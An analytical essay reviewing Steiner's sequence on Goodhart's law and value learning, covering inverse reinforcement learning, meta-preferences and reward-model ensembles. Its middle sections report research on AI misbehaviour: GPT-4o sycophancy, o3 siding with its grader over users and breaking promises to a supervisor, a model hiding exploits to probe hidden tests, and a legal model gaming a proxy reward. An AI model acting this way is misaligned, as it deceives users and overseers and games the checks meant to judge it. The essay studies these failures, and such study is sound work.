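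The checks before release relied partly on the same kind of approval. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, and OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good. But none of the evaluations required for release tested for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off". OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

In the lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, Lambert distinguishes this kind of failure from overfitting. Training improves its target even on new examples, but the target is not what people wanted. The GPT-4o case is less clear-cut than the covered camera, because OpenAI had changed several things at once and offered only an early assessment of the cause. The users also saw everything the model wrote, and some people do want agreement. Calling the result a failure in Steiner's terms requires arguing that a wish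 for sound advice explains more of these users' behaviour than a wish for praise does. That is plausible for someone deciding whether to quit a job, but less so for someone who just wants cheering up.

The GPT-4o episode can't show whether a model is pursuing approval as such. When a grader rewards what the developers intended, a model that follows the grader behaves exactly like one that follows the developers. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, separated the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards one style of code and users prefer another. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are swapped. The measure is how much more often the first copy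 uses the first style:

gap = rate(grader rewards it, users oppose it) − rate(grader opposes it, users prefer it)

A positive gap means that the model favors what the grader rewards over what someone else wants. The researchers had to put the two in conflict because a model told only what the grader rewards might infer that users want the same thing. As a check, they applied the method to a model that another group had trained to cheat for reward. On one style choice, its gap was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

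*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tests several stages of a reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's o3 model. Over the run, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users and developers, while its choices between other parties changed little. The paper also describes an honesty test in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needs to finish its task.

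| Stage of training | Broke promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so it would have looked better on a test that rewarded honesty.

These versions of o3 had no safety training, and the results apply only to the situations tested. The graders were automated, so they are only an analogue of Steiner's "like" button. The results still complicate Steiner's contrast, because the model sometimes wrote in its reasoning that the developers wanted something else, but acted on its prediction of what the grader rewarded. An AI can therefore represent the difference between what people want and what earns approval without acting on it.

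### Outputs that people cannot judge

In the third case, the plan the AI rates highest is so strange that people have no competent preference about it, though it is neither obviously bad nor a trick. Steiner doubts this would happen by chance. It is more likely after developers have patched the system against adversarial examples and manipulation, leaving only odd options that pass every check.

As Steiner suspected in the second post, people then judge the plan by where it came from. Steiner wants to explain this without appealing to True Values that a trustworthy adviser serves even when its proposals look strange. The alternative explanation is that people have preferences about how an AI should interpret them and settle their conflicts, and they doubt that a simple label-predictor has respected these preferences. Studying the plan may not remove the doubt. Steiner compares this to an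 ordinary chess player who competently prefers winning but can't tell whether a plan from Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, is good.

The comparison with chess explains why distrust can be reasonable. But chess is easier in one respect, because everybody can see who won when the game ends, and there may never be such a test for a plan that settles a moral conflict.

In the closest measured case, the questions still have correct answers. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model for legal reasoning on a proxy reward and tested it on 320 new examples. The model's answers became longer, with more citations and legal jargon, and a score for how lawyerly they looked rose from 0.84 to 0.98. Accuracy fell by 43 percentage points. The model got 141 examples wrong that it had got right before training, and got only 4 right that it had previously got wrong. A reader without legal training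 could easily prefer the worse answers, although the study did not test human readers. An expert could correct these mistakes, but no expert could do so in Steiner's case, because nobody has a competent preference about the output.

### Predicting human text

An AI can also learn from unlabeled human text. In self-supervised learning, a model learns to predict the missing or next part of its data. One could use such a model to predict how a person would respond to a proposed action, and treat the prediction as a rating. More ambitious schemes would predict the conclusions of a whole civilization, or of many people working together on questions about human values.

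If an AI searches for the prompt or action with the most favourable predicted response, the earlier failures recur. These schemes therefore tend to avoid strong optimization and rely mostly on the predicted humans, much as a quantilizer relies on its base distribution.

Steiner's example is Codex, a code-writing model OpenAI released in 2021. OpenAI later reused the name for the coding agent that built the fake compiler. A user typed a description or the start of a program, Codex predicted how the text would continue, and the user treated the prediction as a solution. Steiner thinks Goodhart's law could still apply, even though nobody had programmed Codex to choose actions by their consequences. To predict good code, a model may have to work out what different pieces of code would do, and pick accordingly. In that sense Codex had partly learned what people want from code.

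The model also learned everything else about programmers, in a "big inseparable mishmash of human biases, preferences, decision-making heuristics, and habits". If 30% of programmers forget a safety check in a certain situation, a perfect predictor will also omit the check 30% of the time. Omitting it less often would make the predictions less accurate.

For the same reason, simply asking a predictor for superhuman answers won't work. Its data contain no examples of them, so a prompt describing a brilliant future system takes the model outside what it has learned. Steiner expects the result to be nonsense, or text over-optimized for human approval. The safer plan is to predict people at roughly human level but much faster, and to combine many predictions without optimizing any of them hard. Steiner concedes that this may be weak by the standards of superhuman AI, and suggests using it for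 a limited task, such as helping to design a better value learner.

Coding models are no longer trained by prediction alone. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update describes the usual process, in which developers first train a predictor, then fine-tune it on examples of ideal answers, and finally apply reinforcement learning. The last stage rewards code that scores well, for instance by passing tests, even if it doesn't resemble what a person would write. This could take models past human level in a way that prediction alone can't, but it also reintroduces a proxy to optimize. Lambert identifies exploiting graders and tests in this kind of training as the current form of over-optimization.

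It also removes a protection that Steiner had noted. In training, Codex was rewarded for accurate predictions and, some theoretical worries aside, could not improve its score by tampering with the computer it ran on. A coding agent can often inspect and change the system around it. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that the o3 versions took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42% of runs. They also cite an evaluation by METR, an organization that tests AI models, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests.

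## Learning from a model of the human, and Goodhart's law without true values

### Inferring values from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers what someone values from what they do, given an assumption about how they choose. A common assumption is that people usually choose well but make random mistakes, and that worse mistakes are exponentially rarer. The probability of choosing option a is then proportional to the exponential of its value:

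P(a) = exp(v(a)) / Σ exp(v(b)), summing over every available option b

Suppose Steiner's reluctant addict takes the drug 90% of the time. The odds are 9 to 1, so the formula puts the drug's value ln 9, or about 2.2 units, above that of abstaining. Now suppose a second model includes a craving that pushes the addict towards the drug with a strength of 3 units but doesn't count as something the addict values. The craving and the difference in value must still add up to 2.2, so in this model the drug is worth 0.8 units *less* than abstaining. Both models predict the same behaviour, but an AI that relied on the first would fetch the drug, while an AI that relied on the second would hide it.

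An experiment with a medicine that removes the craving would not settle the matter. The craving model predicts that the addict, once given the medicine, will take the drug only about 31% of the time. If that happens, somebody who never believed in the craving can say that the medicine changed what the addict wants. Everyone would learn what the medicine does, but they would still disagree about what the addict wanted before taking it.

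### Why the simplest model won't do

When two theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this approach doesn't work for inferring what a person wants from their behaviour. They divide a person into a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. Even if the AI knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, any reward function fits that behaviour when paired with a suitable planner. Whatever the AI does, under some reward function it loses at least half as much as it possibly could.

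A preference for simplicity doesn't help, because some absurd explanations are very simple:

- The person wants nothing, and just behaves like this.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and chooses perfectly.
- The person wants to avoid exactly what they do at each moment, and always makes the worst choice.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. In any explanation that fits, running the planner on the reward function gives the person's behaviour. A few more lines of code turn that behaviour into any of the three absurd explanations. So the shortest program for each absurd explanation can't be much longer than the one for the simplest explanation that fits.

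The same goes for reversing a sensible explanation. Flipping the sign of every value and making the planner seek the worst outcome instead of the best leaves the behaviour unchanged and hardly lengthens the program. For example, an addict who values the drug 2.2 units less than abstaining, but tends to pick the worse option, also takes it 90% of the time.

These proofs assume a reasonable programming language, since one could rig a language to make any chosen explanation short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but don't prove, that sensible explanations are considerably more complex than the absurd ones. One reason they give is that a sensible explanation needs a lot of detail. For instance, it would have to account for why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine.

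The theorem implies that Steiner's competence score, which rewards a model for predicting well and penalizes it for complexity, can't exclude the absurd explanations by itself. Excluding them depends on the requirement that a model be "agent-shaped", the step Steiner calls somewhat magical. Armstrong and Mindermann similarly conclude that because people often agree about what others want, they must share what the paper calls normative assumptions, which they could not have learned from observation alone.

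*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by one of the two, contrasts theories of human preferences with theories of physics. If two physical theories always make the same predictions, it makes no practical difference which one we use. The choice between two theories of preferences matters even if they predict the same behavior, because an AI also acts on what it thinks people want.

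None of this proves that True Values don't exist. Armstrong and Mindermann refer to a "true decomposition" that the AI can't identify, which is compatible with a V that behaviour doesn't reveal. Their survey of human judgement gives Steiner more support. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, people within one culture disagree about which choices are rational, and the order of questions affects how people assess their own values. If a model is reasonable when people judge it reasonable, there are probably many reasonable models.

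### Cooperative IRL

Steiner's example of an IRL-like scheme is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). According to Steiner, it models the human as a planner who maximizes utility but makes random mistakes, as in the formula above. The original paper, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), instead defines CIRL as a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is. The human can follow any strategy, including deliberately teaching the robot.

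In their example, the human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the human and a staple 0.51. Two staples are then worth 1.02, and one of each is worth 1. But if the human makes two staples and the robot takes that choice at face value, it will conclude that the human strongly prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each loses the human 0.02 now but gains 4.1 later, so it isn't a mistake.

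Steiner's description does fit the robot in the paper's grid-world experiments, which used a version of IRL that assumes noisy choices. In 500 randomly generated tasks, demonstrations designed to teach the robot worked better than ones that simply earned the most reward.

Steiner's main worry about CIRL doesn't depend on this detail. If an action has many possible explanations, an AI that maximizes expected value over them may pick something that scores highly only under an unlikely explanation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that once the robot acts alone, its best policy is to maximize the probability-weighted average of the reward functions it considers possible. This policy is correct in their game because one of those functions is actually the human's, and the human knows which. The game therefore assumes a V from the start, which conflicts with Steiner's view more fundamentally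 than the assumption about mistakes does.

### Meta-preferences

If neither data nor simplicity can determine which model to use, Steiner proposes using people's meta-preferences, which are their preferences about how others infer, model and reconcile their preferences. For example, most people would object to being modelled as someone who always chooses the worst option, and many reluctant addicts don't want others to regard their craving as a value.

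Steiner likes dancing and also likes the taste of sugar, but these two statements rely on different models. The first uses a model that divides a day into activities, such as dancing or taking the bus, and the second uses a model of brief sensations. An AI that compared them crudely might conclude that Steiner should stay at home and eat sugar continuously. Steiner finds this obviously wrong. A single, more detailed model could include this objection, but Steiner doesn't want to be modelled in the greatest possible detail, because that leads to the view that whatever people do is what they wanted.

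Meta-preferences also explain failures that can't be seen in any single decision. Steiner imagines an AI that settles every evenly balanced moral dilemma by choosing the answer that produces the most paperclips. Each decision is defensible, because the arguments on both sides were equally good, but people object to the rule for breaking ties.

Some decisions may never have an obvious answer. Steiner's example is destructive uploading, a hypothetical procedure that copies a person's mind into a computer and destroys the brain. Similar people might disagree about it, and someone's opinion might depend on the order in which they read certain books. Steiner thinks people would judge an AI's decision about uploading mostly by whether they trusted how the AI reached it.

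The approach is circular, because an AI must already model people somehow to learn how they want it to model them. An AI that began with the craving model would count the addict's complaints as evidence, while one with no notion of craving could dismiss them as noise. In *Goodhart: Endgame*, Steiner calls the approach self-referential but acceptable. Any value learner has to start with some assumptions, and even the decision to learn human values rather than evolution's resembles a meta-preference.

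The AI needs a starting point, but having one doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Steiner allows that the outcome depends on where the AI starts, and describes how feedback can fail to correct the AI. A coffee-fetching robot that is about to run over a baby may notice people reaching for its stop button and realize that it has misjudged them. But an AI with a bad enough model may interpret people's reactions as confirmation that it is right, and be just as confident as an AI with a good model.

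The AI may also change the preferences it is trying to learn. Kanwal and Tran argue that people construct preferences through interaction, particularly with adaptive technologies, and they propose treating alignment as control over how preferences develop. This complicates Steiner's approach, because an AI could influence people until they approved of how it modelled them.

### Relative Goodhart

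Steiner can now restate Goodhart's law without V by replacing "proxy" with "one model" and "True Values" with "other models", especially those that seem obvious when people talk about what they want. The result, Relative Goodhart, is a warning that a world made extremely good according to one reasonable interpretation of human values is often bad according to others.

Applying the substitution to Garrabrant's four mechanisms gives the following:

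- Regressional: a model's score for an option partly reflects what other models also see in it and partly reflects that model's own quirks. The option with the highest score tends to have both, so other models rate it lower.
- Extremal: the models agree in ordinary life, where people developed them. The options that one model scores extremely highly may be far from ordinary life, and there the models disagree.
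- Causal: two models usually rise and fall together, but an AI can raise one without affecting the other. For example, a drug that produced the feeling of having danced would satisfy a model of someone's sensations but not a model of how they spend their evenings.
- Adversarial: somebody who knows which model an AI uses arranges for it to approve of what they want, although other models would object.

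Steiner sees this as an opportunity, because anyone can compare two models, whereas measuring a proxy's distance from V would require knowing V, which nobody does. It is hard to decide which models count as reasonable, though. If Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed models count, then any option that is better under one model is worse under its reverse, and no decision satisfies both. Meta-preferences have to exclude such models for the comparison to be useful.

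Steiner uses "domain of validity" to mean the range of situations in which the remaining models roughly agree. Steiner thinks there is no hidden ideal outcome to discover outside it, because the idea that people have preferences no longer applies there. An AI should therefore be reluctant to take the world into such situations.

Steiner defines the domain by where models agree about preferences, so a situation can lie outside it even if two models always predict the same behaviour. An everyday situation can be outside the domain too. For example, when an addict is at home with a supply of the drug, the two models disagree completely about what would be good for the addict.

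### Ten opinions about a meal

Steiner uses the choice of a meal to show what might lead an AI to leave the domain. Ten models rate one meal out of 10. Nine give it 2, but the tenth gives it 1,000. The table adds two other meals for comparison.

| Ratings | Mean | Median | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models say 2, one says 1,000 | 101.8 | 2 | 2 |
| All ten say 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Nine models say 8, one says −1,000 | −92.8 | 8 | −1,000 |

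An AI that ranks the meals by mean rating serves the first one. Ranking by the median avoids that meal but can't distinguish the other two, because the median ignores how low a single model's rating is. Steiner suggests giving more weight to pessimistic models, or penalizing options that some models rate far higher than others do. An extreme version of this is to rank options by their lowest rating. That picks the meal that all ten models rate well, but it also means that one model's low rating can rule out a plan.

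Steiner claims that such caution makes no sense if one of the models is the true one and the AI doesn't know which. The AI should then average the models' numbers, weighting each by the probability that its model is right. This is correct if the ten models are equally likely to be right and their numbers measure value on a common scale, because a one-in-ten chance of 1,000 is then worth more than a certain 8.

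But someone who believes in True Values can have other reasons for caution. They may doubt that any meal deserves 1,000 out of 10, and capping the rating at 10 lowers the first meal's mean to 2.8. Or they may think the enthusiastic model is unlikely to be right. If that model's probability is below about 0.6%, the first meal's mean is lower than the second's. The optimizer's curse is another reason to distrust the highest estimate.

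The common scale is also a problem. Armstrong and Mindermann note that multiplying a reward function by a positive number doesn't change which behaviour is best, so we can't tell from behaviour alone whether one model's 1,000 equals another's 10. Yet dividing all the enthusiastic model's ratings by 100 would make the second meal's mean higher than the first's. Steiner acknowledges that comparing preferences across models is an open problem.

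So caution doesn't require giving up the idea of True Values. But if one model is true, evidence can in principle identify it, and the AI can then ignore the others. Steiner thinks several models may remain reasonable even when the AI has all the evidence, and their disagreement is still a reason to avoid the meal.

### Ensembles of reward models

A commenter on the fourth post proposed training several models separately and treating regions where they disagree as unsafe. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tried this with reward models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using a set-up like Gao and colleagues'. They scored each answer either by the lowest rating in the ensemble or by the average rating minus a penalty for disagreement, much as Steiner suggests. With best-of-n sampling, these methods practically eliminated over-optimization and improved performance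 by up to 70%. With reinforcement learning, they reduced over-optimization, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reported less encouraging results in *Helping or Herding?*, finding that reward models which perform similarly on familiar data can give very different scores once a language model has adapted to them. Ensembles helped, especially when the members had been through separate pretraining, the initial stage of learning from large amounts of text. But the language model still exploited some errors that every member made, because averaging the scores or taking the lowest can't remove a shared error.

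Disagreement between reward models can also help repair them, as in Bukharin and colleagues' adversarial training, but their search too would miss any error the models share.

These ensembles are too uniform for Steiner's purpose. Their members all learn to predict the same kind of human judgement, so they might all approve of a picture placed over a camera. An ensemble closer to Relative Goodhart would contain different accounts of what the person wants, including one that represents the person's mistaken belief about the room.

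### Replies to the later posts

One commenter thought talk of models was an unnecessary detour. In the commenter's phrasing, people have many preferences, which sometimes conflict, especially in unfamiliar situations. In the trolley problem, where killing one person saves several, a dislike of killing conflicts with a wish to save lives. Steiner accepted this phrasing but not the comparison with "subagents", parts of a person that pursue their own goals. To Steiner, that word suggests a couple of dozen separate entities that bargain, whereas Steiner has in mind something like 10,000 overlapping models, most of which don't bargain. The commenter answered that Steiner had missed the point, which was only that researchers can study how an AI models people and how human motivation works in parallel.

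The simpler phrasing works for the trolley problem, but it leaves out part of the addict's case, where the observers disagree about whether the pull towards the drug is a preference at all. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that preferences fail to capture the "thick semantic content" of human values, which would be an objection to both phrasings.

A commenter on the final post argued that an AI can't always avoid strange situations, as Steiner wants it to, because sometimes every option lies outside past data, particularly if people want AI to invent new technologies. Defining the domain of validity by agreement among models of people's preferences helps somewhat. Nearly every reasonable model might favour a new vaccine, for example, even though it is unlike anything in the data. Uploading people is a harder case because the models disagree, and refusing to upload anyone is also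 a decision. The commenter agreed with Steiner that situations chosen specifically to produce strange evaluations are very problematic.

A commenter asked how the sequence compared with the work of Armstrong, the source of its central ideas. Steiner replied that their priorities differed. Steiner is less interested in building imperfect models of people with existing tools, and more interested in new techniques that could learn the whole structure of such models. As the commenter understood it, Armstrong thinks an AI must end up with a utility function, because systems without one would tend to change themselves.

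Roger Dearnaley, who also writes about value learning on LessWrong, called the sequence "excellent" and said it reached about the same conclusion as his own work. He compares value learning to a soft science, where researchers experiment cautiously and don't trust a model beyond the range its evidence supports. The comparison is a good practical argument for staying within the domain of validity, though scientists take the same care with questions that have a single right answer.

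### Four tests for a value-learning scheme

*Goodhart: Endgame* turns these ideas into four tests. A scheme should be sensitive to the broad range of human values, let people express their meta-preferences, be conservative about pushing the world into unfamiliar states, and avoid obviously bad outcomes. Steiner applies them to three approaches:

| Approach | Range of values | Meta-preferences | Conservatism | Obviously bad outcomes |
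|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly human supervision | Broad, given enough effort | Uncertain | Usually, if supervisors notice the danger | Avoids them while people understand the AI's actions |
| Avoiding large effects | Says little | Only within narrow limits | Strong | Can still allow them in familiar situations |
| Imitating human reasoning | Broad | Allows an important but restricted set | Relies on imitated human judgement | Somewhat better than people |

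Supervision can be as simple as inspecting the whole pool before giving a dolphin its fish. This works as long as the inspectors understand what they see, and Steiner expects it to fail dramatically when they don't. Limiting an AI's effects has to be combined with other methods, but meta-preferences are hard to handle in a separate component because people can have preferences about how the whole AI works.

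An AI that imitates human reasoning does best on these tests, if someone can build one. Its designers would also want it to think faster, longer and better than people do. Steiner worries that large improvements could produce behaviour that no longer reflects the human values in the reasoning it copies. What counts as "better" reasoning would again depend on people's meta-preferences.
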